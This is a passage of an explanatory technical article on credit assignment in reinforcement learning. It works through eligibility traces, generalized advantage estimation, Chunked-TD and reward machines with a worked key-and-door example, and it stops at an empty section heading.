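# Credit assignment across multi-step state sequences in reinforcement learning

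## What credit assignment is and why a final score is hard to divide

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, using rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it did. The agent shifts its behaviour towards whatever led to higher rewards. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of its decisions led to them. Suppose the agent loses a forty-move game of chess in which every move it made was sound except the nineteenth, a blunder that lost a knight. A common reward scheme for chess, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses as an example, gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with nothing before the game ends. The agent therefore receives a single −1 for all forty moves, which doesn't show that the nineteenth was the mistake.

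Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, raised the problem in 1961. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) quotes him as saying that learning depends on "distributing credit for success of a complex strategy" over all the choices that went into it. Minsky considered splitting the credit evenly, so that each decision in a task of a million decisions gets a millionth. He thought this could work where the decisions hardly depend on one another, and that machines built on it would be correspondingly weak problem-solvers. In the lost chess game, an even split takes one fortieth of a point from the blunder and the same from every good move.

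Passing the whole result to every step has the same defect. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes how training then reinforces redundant actions because they happened to occur in a success, and suppresses useful ones because they occurred in a failure. Thirty-nine of the forty chess moves are wrongly suppressed in this way.

### States, returns, values and advantages

A *state* is the situation in which the agent finds itself, an *action* is what it does there, and a *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run of a game or task, from its first state to its end. The *return* from step *t* is the sum of the rewards from that step to the last step, *T*:

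$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k$$

Here *rₖ* is the reward at step *k*, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. A reward *n* steps away counts γⁿ as much as an immediate one, so all rewards count equally when γ = 1.

The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under its present policy. The action-value Q is the same expectation once the agent has also settled on a particular action, and the *advantage* is the difference between the two:

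$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

Reward is *dense* when it comes at many steps, as in a game that gives a point for every apple collected, and *sparse* when it comes rarely, often only at the end. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sparse reward from delayed reward, which people often treat as the same thing, because an action with a delayed effect may still change the outcome very often, whereas in a sparse task hardly any action changes it at all.

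### The key-and-door game

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) uses a three-dimensional video game in which the agent can pick up a key in one room, then collects apples in a second, and can open a door to a reward in a third if it has the key. A three-step version is enough to be instructive. The player either takes the key (K) or leaves it (N), each half the time, then walks down a corridor (C) and arrives at a door (D). The player wins a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if it has the key and 0.1 if it doesn't. The corridor and the door look the same in both cases.

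With γ = 1, the value of the start is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Taking the key has an action-value of 0.9, so its advantage is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. Leaving it has an action-value of 0.1, so its advantage is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4.

The player reaches the door with the key half the time and without it half the time. D looks the same either way, so its value is the average, 0.5. A method that judged the key by the value of what it leads to would therefore find 0.5 after both K and N, and would give the key no credit. Looking at whole sequences reveals the difference, since K-C-D wins 90% of the time and N-C-D wins 10% of the time.

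Even when the sequences are known, a single result can mislead. In one episode out of twenty, the player leaves the key and wins anyway. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* argues that credit should reflect an action's causal effect on the return, and illustrates this with a small branching task. On one branch the last action decides the reward. On the other a fair coin decides it regardless of the action, so the last action should receive zero credit, win or lose. Pignatelli and colleagues draw a related distinction between credit and optimality. If the first action alone fixes the outcome, every later action is optimal, because no alternative does better, but none of them contributes to the outcome, as with walking down the corridor.

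### Why the noise grows with irrelevant decisions

The simplest way to learn from returns is the plain policy gradient. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and after each episode the agent changes them by an amount proportional to

$$\Delta\theta = G_0 \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Each term in the sum is the direction in parameter space that makes the action at step *t* more likely. The method multiplies every term by the same number, the return of the whole episode, so it doesn't identify which decisions mattered. It relies on averaging over enough episodes that actions that help appear in more wins than actions that do not.

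Averaging over episodes gives the correct gradient, but individual updates vary around it, as the key-and-door game shows. Suppose one parameter controls the choice between K and N through the logistic function, starting at even odds. The direction term is then +½ for K and −½ for N. An episode that takes the key and wins (probability 0.45) moves the parameter by +½, one that leaves the key and wins (probability 0.05) moves it by −½, and a loss, with return 0, leaves it unchanged. The mean update is 0.2, which is the correct gradient, and the variance is 0.085.

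Suppose the player also makes *n* choices in the corridor that have no effect on the door, such as whether to walk along the left or the right wall. Each choice has even odds and its own parameter. Half of all episodes are wins whichever wall the player chooses, so each of these parameters moves by +½ a quarter of the time and by −½ a quarter of the time. Each parameter's update therefore has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.125. This brings the total variance to 0.085 + 0.125*n*, while the useful part of the update stays at 0.2. The table gives the number of episodes the agent must average over before the variance falls to the square of the useful part, 0.04.

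| Irrelevant choices | Episodes, using the raw return | Episodes, using the return minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 34 | 17 |
| 40 | 128 | 64 |
| 100 | 315 | 157 |

The right-hand column shows the results after subtracting a *baseline*, here the value of the starting state, from every return. This halves the figures for long corridors, but they still grow linearly with corridor length.

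*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) gives a general version of this. If the only reward is a final one between 0 and 1, and the direction terms have a mean squared size below a constant C, the variance of the plain policy gradient over H steps is at most CH. When rewards accumulate along the way, the standard bounds grow with the cube of H. The ratio of noise to signal need not grow as fast as these upper bounds allow. A longer task may also have a larger gradient, as in the paper's control tasks.

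Rewards unrelated to the decision also add noise. Hung and colleagues showed that when a task has an unrelated middle phase, the variance of that phase's rewards adds directly to the noise, and once that variance is large, the signal-to-noise ratio falls in inverse proportion to it. In one of their experiments, the agent had to look for a coloured square, spend thirty seconds collecting apples, and then pick the matching square. When the apples were worthless, agents with a discount factor close enough to 1 learned to look for the square. When each apple was worth five points and the reward variance was 630, none of the conventional agents learned to do so. The delay was the same in both cases, so delay alone cannot explain the failure. In their key-and-door task, agents with an ordinary recurrent network and no discounting learned to fetch the key when the apple rewards varied little, but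 did steadily worse as the variance rose.

A baseline only partly solves this problem. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) analyzes a case where the steps are independent, so all rewards after the current one are noise when evaluating the current action. A learned value function soon accounts for the mean of that noise, but the variance remains.

Using the advantage itself in place of the episode's return would remove this variance. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list several quantities that can replace the return in the formula, including the reward after the action, the action-value and the advantage, and note that the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. In the key-and-door game, the true advantage of every choice of wall is zero, so the parameters for those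 choices would never move. The key's parameter would move by exactly 0.2 in every episode, because +0.4 × ½ and −0.4 × −½ both equal 0.2, so one episode would be enough however long the corridor was. But the agent doesn't know the advantages and has to estimate them, which is the original problem in another form.

Length alone does not necessarily make a task hard to learn. Wang (2020) proved in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* that when the states are few enough to list and the total reward stays between 0 and 1, the experience an agent needs can grow with only the logarithm of the number of steps. This refuted a conjecture that the experience needed must grow polynomially. The proof relies on an algorithm that evaluates all the policies in a class together, rather than adjusting one policy after each game. The linear growth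 in the table is therefore a property of the plain policy gradient, and a better method might avoid it.

### Three questions that people run together

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) gives separate measures for three things that discussions of long tasks tend to mix up: what the reward depends on, what the agent can observe, and how learning passes credit back to earlier decisions. The *reward memory length* is the smallest number of recent observations that predicts the current reward as well as the full history does. The *policy memory length* is the number of recent observations the agent's choice of action depends on. The *credit assignment length* is the number of steps that must pass after a decision before the best action has collected more reward than any inferior one.

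In the three-step game, the reward at the door depends on what happened at the start, so the reward memory length is three. The best policy needs no memory, because no decisions remain after it takes the key at the start. The credit assignment length is three, since taking the key earns nothing extra until the door. Ni and colleagues estimated these lengths for many published tasks, some of which need memory or credit assignment but not both.

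| Task | Memory the best policy needs | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze (recall an early cue at a junction) | whole episode, up to 1,500 steps | 1 |
| Umbrella Length (an early choice pays off at the end) | 1 | whole episode, up to 100 steps |
| Key-to-Door | short | whole episode, up to 530 steps |
| Active T-Maze (go and find the cue first) | whole episode, up to 500 steps | whole episode |

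Ni and colleagues found that giving agents a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, let them use observations from 1,500 steps earlier but did not improve their long-term credit assignment.

A small change to the key-and-door game shows why a better memory might not be enough. If a sign on the door reads "you have the key" or "you have no key", there are two door states, worth 0.9 and 0.1, and the current state contains all the information relevant to the chance of winning. Reward machines, small automata that track which milestones the agent has passed, can supply this kind of record. The agent still has to learn that its choice two steps earlier determines which door state it will reach. This requires some way to carry information about the outcome back to that choice, as eligibility traces do by keeping a fading record of recent states.

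In chess, the current position is enough to judge the rest of the game if it comes with a record of castling and en passant rights, earlier positions that might repeat, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. The rest of the game's history doesn't matter. But if a player loses a knight on move nineteen and receives a reward of −1 after move forty, credit must still be passed back through twenty-one moves to reach the mistake.

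### Credit assignment and exploration

An agent may also fail because it has never seen a success. Pignatelli and colleagues use the key and door example to separate this from a failure of credit assignment. Finding the key and opening the door for the first time depends on chance and on how the agent explores. Once the agent has had such an episode, the credit assignment method has to identify from it that the key mattered.

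In the three-step game, exploration is easy because the agent takes the key in half of all episodes. If the key were behind ten left-or-right turns, all of which had to be correct, an agent turning at random would find it on average once in 1,024 episodes. A rule for dividing credit can't help an agent that has no recorded episode in which the key was found.

In practice it is hard to tell whether exploration or credit assignment has failed. Pignatelli and colleagues point to studies in which common algorithms had a few successes but learned little from them, and in which replaying those successes more often brought large improvements. That suggests poor use of experience rather than a failure to explore. They would like to compare methods by the smallest share of successful episodes each needs to start converging on the best policy, and they regard finding that share as a fundamental open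 question.

### Estimator bias and changed objectives

The plain policy gradient estimate is noisy but correct on average. Most methods for reducing the noise introduce some bias, which can arise in two ways that need different fixes.

*Estimator bias* is a systematic error in measuring credit for the intended objective. In Hung and colleagues' terms, an update is biased when its average differs from the true gradient of the expected return. Discounting is the familiar example. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size, which lowers the variance but also hides distant consequences. Suppose the door is 200 steps from the key, and a player who leaves the key immediately picks up a coin worth 0.2. Without discounting, taking the key is worth 0.9 and leaving it 0.3. With γ = 0.99, taking it is worth about 0.12 and leaving it about 0.21, so the agent learns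 to leave the key. More episodes would only reinforce that choice. Schulman and colleagues call bias more pernicious than variance because a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

A *changed objective* is a different fault, in which the added rewards make another policy optimal. The agent may still measure everything correctly. Suppose a designer wants quick games and adds a bonus of 1 for walking straight past the key. Leaving the key now returns 1.1 on average and taking it returns 0.9, so a perfect learner leaves it. Any bonus above 0.8 has this effect. The fix is to change the reward, because better credit estimates would only lead the agent to the wrong policy sooner.

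Whether discounting introduces an error depends on the goal of the task. Schulman and colleagues aim to maximize the total undiscounted reward and use the discount factor γ only to reduce variance, so for them it biases the estimator. If the designer prefers early rewards, the discount is part of the objective and introduces no error.

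## Returns over several steps and eligibility traces

The usual estimate of an action's advantage combines the rewards received after the action with the agent's estimate of a later state's value. Methods of this kind differ mainly in how many steps of real reward they count before using the estimated value.

### From one step to the whole episode

*Temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, counts a single step. The agent keeps an estimate *V* of the value of each state. When it moves from one state to the next, it compares the old estimate with the reward it received plus the estimate for the new state. The difference is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

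$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new figure. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Updating one estimate from another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. A chess program that rates a position as even, makes a move and then rates the new position as lost can lower its rating of the earlier position without waiting for checkmate.

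A *Monte Carlo* method doesn't bootstrap. The agent plays to the end and moves each estimate towards the return it actually got. Between the two lies the *n-step return*, which counts *n* real rewards and then adds the estimated value of the state the agent has reached:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

With *n* = 1, the *n*-step return is the temporal-difference target. If the episode ends within *n* steps, there is no later state to value, so the *n*-step return equals the Monte Carlo return.

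An *n*-step return covers the next *n* rewards and changes only how the agent estimates value. Despite its name, it doesn't reward the agent for passing through a particular pattern of *n* states. For example, the two-step return after taking the key is two rewards of zero plus the value of the door, and the player gets no reward for having done K and then C. A *k*-step state pattern covers the current state and the *k* states before it.

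*Assigning Credit and Blame to Paths*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a limitation of longer returns. Suppose the agent makes a good move and then a bad one that loses 10 points, when better moves were available. The two-step return includes that loss in its estimate of the good move's value. This is right for evaluating the policy the agent is following, which sometimes makes the bad move, but it is a poor estimate of the good move's value under the best policy.

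It is also hard to know which *n* to choose. The *λ-return* avoids choosing by averaging all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for each extra step:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)}$$

At λ = 0.9, the one-step return has a weight of 10%, the two-step return 9% and the three-step return 8.1%. Any n-step return that would extend past the end of the episode equals the full return, which therefore gets all the remaining weight. λ = 0 gives one-step learning, and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo.

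The key-and-door game, with no discounting and with C and D both valued at 0.5, has three returns to average for the choice at the start. One step leads to the corridor, worth 0.5, and two steps lead to the door, also worth 0.5. Three steps lead to the result, which averages 0.9 after K and 0.1 after N. The weights are 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ and λ², so the average target after K is

$$0.5(1-\lambda) + 0.5(1-\lambda)\lambda + 0.9\lambda^2 = 0.5 + 0.4\lambda^2$$

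and after N it is 0.5 − 0.4λ². The gap between them is 0.8λ². It is 0 at λ = 0, so one-step learning never finds out that the key matters. It is 0.648 at λ = 0.9, and only at λ = 1 does it reach the true figure of 0.8.

### Eligibility traces run the same computation backwards

To compute a λ-return the agent needs rewards it hasn't received yet. An *eligibility trace* gets the same result from the past. The agent keeps a number for each state, or for each pair of a state and an action. It adds 1 when it visits the state and multiplies the number by γλ at every later step. Whenever a TD error occurs, the agent updates all its estimates at once, each in proportion to its trace:

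$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s)$$

The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* describe the trace as "a short-term, fading memory". They recommend the forward view for theory and intuition and the backward view for computation.

The two views agree because a λ-return is a sum of TD errors in disguise. Subtracting the current estimate from it gives

$$G_t^{\lambda} - V(s_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

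An error *l* steps later therefore counts (γλ)ˡ towards the present state, and (γλ)ˡ is exactly what remains of the state's trace by then.

In the key-and-door game the estimate stays at 0.5 until the door, so the TD errors at the start and in the corridor are zero. A win at the door produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and a loss produces −0.5. The trace of K has decayed to λ² by then, so K receives +0.5λ² after a win and −0.5λ² after a loss. With the key the player wins nine times in ten, so the average is 0.45λ² − 0.05λ² = 0.4λ², as in the forward calculation.

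### Generalized advantage estimation

The same sum can serve as the advantage in a policy gradient. Schulman and colleagues call it the *generalized advantage estimator*:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Schulman and colleagues start from the first *k* TD errors. In the discounted sum of these errors, each intermediate value estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the k-step return minus the value of the current state, which is an estimate of the advantage. Averaging these estimates over all *k* with the weights of the λ-return gives the formula above. Other researchers had proposed the formula in 1998 and 2009, and Schulman and colleagues added an analysis that allowed its use with a wider range of algorithms.

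Both γ and λ reduce the influence of distant events, but a γ below 1 biases the estimate of the undiscounted objective however accurate the value function is, while a λ below 1 introduces bias only where the value function is wrong. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was lower than the best γ, and they suggest this difference in bias as the reason.

Their experiments support intermediate values of λ. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, λ between 0.92 and 0.99 gave the best results, averaged over 21 runs. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99, and the robot had a fast and stable gait after the equivalent of 5.8 days of practice. One-step estimates, with λ = 0, were too biased and performed poorly. When the robot had to stand up from lying on its back, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. In all the robot tasks, the robot receives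 a reward every hundredth of a second, for forward speed or head height, so these results are weak evidence about a game with one reward at the end.

Schulman and colleagues update the policy before refitting the value function to the new episodes. If the value function were refitted first and matched those episodes perfectly, every TD error would be zero and the policy would not change.

### Bias, variance and what the state records

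In the key-and-door game as it stands, setting λ below 1 adds bias without making the advantage estimate for K more reliable. The estimate averages 0.4λ² with a standard deviation of 0.3λ², so lowering λ shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. The usual reason for lowering λ, accepting some bias in exchange for less variance, therefore doesn't justify it here. More episodes don't remove the bias, because 0.5 is the door's correct average value.

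Suppose the state includes the same information about the key as the sign on the door did, but from the corridor onwards. The first TD error then equals the true advantage, which is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 after K and −0.4 after N. The target after K averages 0.9 for every λ, so λ affects only the noise.

| λ | Gap between K and N, key hidden | Gap, key recorded | Variance of the target after K, key recorded |
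|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.8 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.09 |

So the best λ is 1 when the state hides the key and 0 when the state records it and the values are right. Schulman and colleagues explain the difference with a *response function*, which splits an action's advantage according to when the rewards arrive:

$$\chi(l; s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t]$$

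For taking the key, the TD error is 0 at the start, 0 in the corridor and +0.4 at the door. A good but imperfect value function moves part of this response to the moment of the choice. A perfect one moves all of it, so the later TD errors are only noise and the agent can safely ignore them.

The agent has to learn the values first, and one-step learning does this slowly. Suppose the result comes 100 steps after the key, every state records whether the agent has the key, all estimates start at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. After the first episode, only the last state before the result has a new estimate. The change then moves back at most one state per episode, and each update moves a state's estimate only a tenth of the way toward the next state's. The agent has to take the key about 1,000 times before the estimate for taking it has moved, on average, halfway from 0.5 to 0.9, compared with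 seven times using Monte Carlo updates.

### The assumption that recent decisions matter more

Because the trace fades at every step, the decision just before a result gets the most credit and the earliest gets the least. The trace measures only how recent a decision was, so hindsight methods try to add a test of whether the decision changed anything. Recency is a reasonable guide to credit in a game of catch, where the last movement of the hand matters most, but a bad one when an early choice determines the outcome.

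Suppose the corridor is long, the state omits the key, and the player again makes an irrelevant choice of wall at each of the *L* corridor steps. The gap between K and N falls to 0.8λ^(L+1), while the wall choices still receive credit because their traces have decayed less. With 40 steps and λ = 0.9, the last choice of wall receives about 68 times as much credit or blame as the key. The credit for wall choices averages out to zero only over many episodes. The table applies generalized advantage estimation and counts episodes by the same test as the earlier table of irrelevant choices.

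| Corridor steps | Gap at λ = 0.9 | Episodes, λ = 0.9 | Episodes, λ = 0.99 | Episodes, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 60 | 19 | 17 |
| 40 | 0.011 | about 38,000 | 98 | 64 |
| 100 | 0.00002 | about 12 billion | 509 | 157 |

Researchers often reduce variance with a setting that makes this game unlearnable. If the state recorded the key and the values were correct, λ = 0 would give the exact advantage of every choice. Fading traces are therefore harmless when the value function already reflects the consequences of the early decision, and they do the most damage when it can't.

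### Expected eligibility traces

An ordinary trace credits only the path the agent took. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (van Hasselt, Madjiheurem et al., 2021) gives the example of an agent that collects a key, opens a door and finds an unexpected reward. The trace credits picking up that key, but not picking up a spare key that would have opened the same door.

Their method replaces the trace of the current episode with the average trace over all the ways of arriving at the current state:

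$$z(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,e_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The agent learns the expected trace *z* by moving its estimate for each state towards the traces it observes there. It then multiplies each TD error by *z* instead of the ordinary trace, so one surprising reward updates the value estimates along every path that the agent has learned may lead to the current state. The parameter η interpolates between the two kinds of trace, giving the expected trace at η = 0 and the ordinary trace at η = 1.

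van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, with exact expected traces, the average update is the same as with ordinary traces and the variance is equal or lower. The proof requires the current state to contain everything relevant about the past, and the key-and-door game shows why. When the door looks the same either way, half the visits to it follow K and half follow N, so the expected trace at the door is λ²/2 for each. A win adds 0.25λ² to both choices and a loss takes 0.25λ² from both. Ordinary traces did at least tell K from N, and averaging them removes the difference. With the key recorded in the state the problem goes away.

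In the experiments, expected traces did best where many paths lead to the same state. One test sent the agent at random down one of up to 128 parallel chains, each four states long, which all ended in the same state. The final reward was +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. After 1,024 episodes, error rose quickly with the number of chains for ordinary traces but more slowly for expected traces, because each unexpected final reward corrected the estimates in many chains at once. Expected traces also learned faster than ordinary traces on two Atari games, *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, though this is a small sample and the paper did not present the scores as competitive with the best systems of the time. When the agent is also improving its policy, the paths it takes to each state keep changing, so the expected trace has to be updated to match. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that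 learning it with a fairly large step size helped.

### Chunked-TD

Ramesh, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, keep ordinary traces but let λ vary from step to step. Their method, Chunked-TD, uses a learned model that predicts the next state and reward. At each step, λ is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

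$$\lambda_{t+1} = \hat{P}(x_{t+2} \mid x_{t+1})$$

Here *x* stands for a state and the reward received on entering it. Where the game is predictable, λ is close to 1 and credit passes through undiminished, as if the whole stretch were a single step. Where something unlikely happens, λ is close to 0 and the agent bootstraps. The idea comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's early 1990s work on compressing sequences by dropping whatever a network could already predict. A poor model gives low probabilities to real events, so the method falls back towards one-step learning. An agent that trains on a model's simulated episodes lacks this protection against the model's mistakes.

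In a version of the key-and-door game with a corridor of 100 numbered squares, no choices along the way and the key hidden, a good model predicts every square with certainty. Only the result is uncertain, at even odds, so the trace of the key halves only once. The gap between K and N is therefore 0.4 at any corridor length, whereas a fixed λ of 0.9 gives a gap of 0.00002 over 100 squares. A gap of 0.4 is still only half the true gap, because the agent bootstraps partly from the door.

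Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks with a separate estimate for every state and action. In one, the best of ten opening actions led through a 20-step chain to a certain reward of 0.01. The other nine all led to one state, from which the agent moved at random to one of 101 rewards averaging zero. Monte Carlo learning estimated those nine actions separately and overrated the ones that had happened to yield high rewards. One-step learning correctly pooled their results but was slow to propagate the 0.01 back along the chain. Chunked-TD bootstrapped at the random state but not along the chain, and soon ranked the best action first. In a 200-step task with random events at only ten of the steps, it made fewer wrong opening choices than any fixed λ across several step sizes.

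The third task is a noisy variant of the key-and-door game. The agent must pick up a key at the start of a 100-step episode and unlock a door near the end to get a treasure worth 0.01. Here the state does record whether the agent has the key. At every step, four switches turn on or off at random, and each one that is on gives a reward of 0.0025. Over the episode, the total reward from the switches has a standard deviation of about 0.025, two and a half times the value of the treasure.

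| Method | Episodes without the treasure, out of 5,000 (mean ± standard deviation, 10 runs) |
|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 1,881 ± 1,950 |
| λ = 0.5 | 2,273 ± 2,076 |
| λ = 0.9 | 2,688 ± 2,119 |
| λ = 1 | 2,261 ± 582 |
| Chunked-TD | 2,285 ± 2,061 |
| Chunked-TD with separate rewards | 669 ± 17 |

The agent did not learn the task reliably with any fixed λ, even with the best step size for each. The standard deviations of around 2,000 suggest that some runs learned it and others hardly did. Plain Chunked-TD was no better, because it bootstraps when the next state is hard to predict, even if the noise has nothing to do with the key. With four random switches, even a perfect model gives the next state a probability of only 1 in 16, so the key's trace vanishes within a few steps.

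The successful version learned a separate value for each source of reward and set λ for each according to how predictable that source was. The key, the door and the treasure are all predictable, so credit for the treasure travelled the full 100 steps without noise from the switches. This version scored about as well as the experiment allowed. The agent had to take some random actions throughout, mostly in the first 500 episodes and one time in ten after that, so even an agent that knew the best policy from the start would have missed the treasure about 670 times. But the environment had already divided the reward by source, which most tasks don't do, and Ramesh and colleagues describe learning such a division as difficult in general. They also leave open how to set λ when states are continuous and a model can't assign a probability to any single next state.

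## Rewards that depend on the history of states

The best value of λ depended on whether the state recorded the key, because the reward at the door depends on an earlier choice. A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. It is *non-Markovian* if earlier events matter too, which makes it a function of the whole history:

$$R : (S \times A)^{*} \to \mathbb{R}$$

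Here *S* is the set of states, *A* is the set of actions, and the asterisk stands for sequences of any finite length.

Many ordinary tasks have rewards of this kind. A robot that must visit A before B should earn its reward at B only if it has already been to A, though B looks the same either way. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin et al., 2020) gives the example of an emergency shutdown at a nuclear power plant, where operators must follow a fixed sequence of steps. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz et al., 2019) uses a tennis serve, which wins the point only if the player gets a whole series of movements right. It contrasts the serve with a shot in the game *Space Invaders*, which scores some time after the player fires. That reward is only delayed, because nothing the player does in between affects it.

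Standard algorithms assume a Markovian reward, so the usual remedy is to add a summary of the past, *xₜ*, to what the agent observes, *oₜ*. The summary is sufficient if the rest of the history wouldn't improve any prediction of the next observation or reward. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, state this condition as an equality of probabilities. If *hₜ* stands for all the observations and actions up to *oₜ*, the condition is

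$$P(r_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(r_t, o_{t+1} \mid x_t, o_t, a_t)$$

In the key-and-door game, one bit recording whether the player took the key is sufficient. The agent can get that bit from a window of recent states, a reward machine or a learned memory.

### A window of recent states

The simplest summary is a *k*-step state pattern, a window of *k* + 1 states. Rajan and colleagues calculate that if a reward follows a sequence of *n* steps and arrives *d* steps late, the agent needs the previous *n* + *d* observation-action pairs. In a key-and-door game with a corridor of *L* cells, the agent chooses a key *L* + 1 states before the door, so *k* must be at least *L* + 1. With a smaller *k*, the window at the door contains no information about the key, and the door's value is again 0.5.

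With |*S*| states there can be up to |*S*|^(*k*+1) windows. Suppose the player again walks along the left or the right wall in each cell, and the state shows which. There are then five states: key, no key, left wall, right wall and door. Most combinations can't happen, but 2^(*L*+1) different windows occur at the door.

| Corridor cells | Steps back to the key | Conceivable windows | Windows that occur at the door | Reward machine states |
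|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 125 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 244 million | 2,048 | 2 |
| 40 | 41 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2.2 trillion | 2 |
| 100 | 101 | 2 × 10⁷¹ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 2 |

Even after a million episodes in a 40-cell corridor, an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each window would almost always reach the door with a window it had not seen before. A neural network can generalize from one window to another, but it still has to learn from wins and losses that only the oldest entry matters. The irrelevant choices make the number of possible windows grow with the corridor's length. Without them, only two windows would occur at the door, however long the corridor.

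*MDP Playground* is a set of small artificial tasks for testing how such features affect learning. In its sequence tasks, the agent earns a reward for passing through particular sequences of *n* distinct states. With eight states, two of which end the episode, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences of length three, and the experimenter sets the fraction that earn a reward. Rajan and colleagues ran standard deep-learning agents on these tasks without giving them the necessary window. Performance fell as the sequences got longer, more sharply than when they delayed the reward instead. At length three, results varied widely between runs of the same agent that differed only in their random seed.

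### Reward machines

A reward machine records only the part of the history that affects the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a tuple ⟨*U*, *u₀*, *F*, *δᵤ*, *δᵣ*⟩. *U* is a finite set of machine states, *u₀* is the first of them, and *F* is a set of terminal states. The machine takes as input a list of events, such as "the agent is at the office", from a set *P*. A *labelling function* works out which events are true after each step. In the simple form of the machine, the other two parts are

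$$\delta_u : U \times 2^{P} \to U \cup F \qquad\qquad \delta_r : U \times 2^{P} \to \mathbb{R}$$

where 2^*P* is the set of all combinations of events. The function *δᵤ* gives the next machine state and *δᵣ* gives the reward.

The key-and-door game needs two events, taking the key and reaching the door, and two machine states besides the end.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
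|---|---|---|---|
| *u₀* (no key) | takes the key | *u₁* | 0 |
| *u₀* (no key) | reaches the door | end | 0.1 |
| *u₁* (has the key) | reaches the door | end | 0.9 |
| either | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

The rewards in the table are the chances of winning, because an ordinary reward machine can output only fixed numbers. Using these chances as rewards doesn't change the optimal policy. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* that two machines whose outputs have the same expected values lead to the same optimal policy.

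The agent then learns over pairs of an environment state and a machine state. The door becomes two states, worth 0.1 and 0.9, as it did with the sign on it. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the reward is Markovian over these pairs and that every policy has the same expected return as in the original task. An algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy for a Markovian reward will therefore find the best policy here. Using two machine states at most doubles the number of states, however long the corridor is.

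The agent can also use the machine to learn about situations it wasn't in. The method of *counterfactual experiences* updates the agent's estimates for all the machine states after every step. A player that reaches the door without the key also updates its estimate for arriving with the key, because the table gives that reward as 0.9. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a one-step method that estimates the action-values of the best policy, still converges to an optimal policy with these extra updates. The proof requires that the machine state have no effect on how the environment changes. If carrying the key slowed the player down and the environment state didn't show it, the extra updates would be wrong.

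A related method trains a separate policy for each move from one machine state to another. It can learn quickly, but each policy completes its own part as fast as it can. For example, an agent delivering coffee in an office goes to the nearest coffee machine even when a farther one would make the whole trip shorter.

### What reward machines can express

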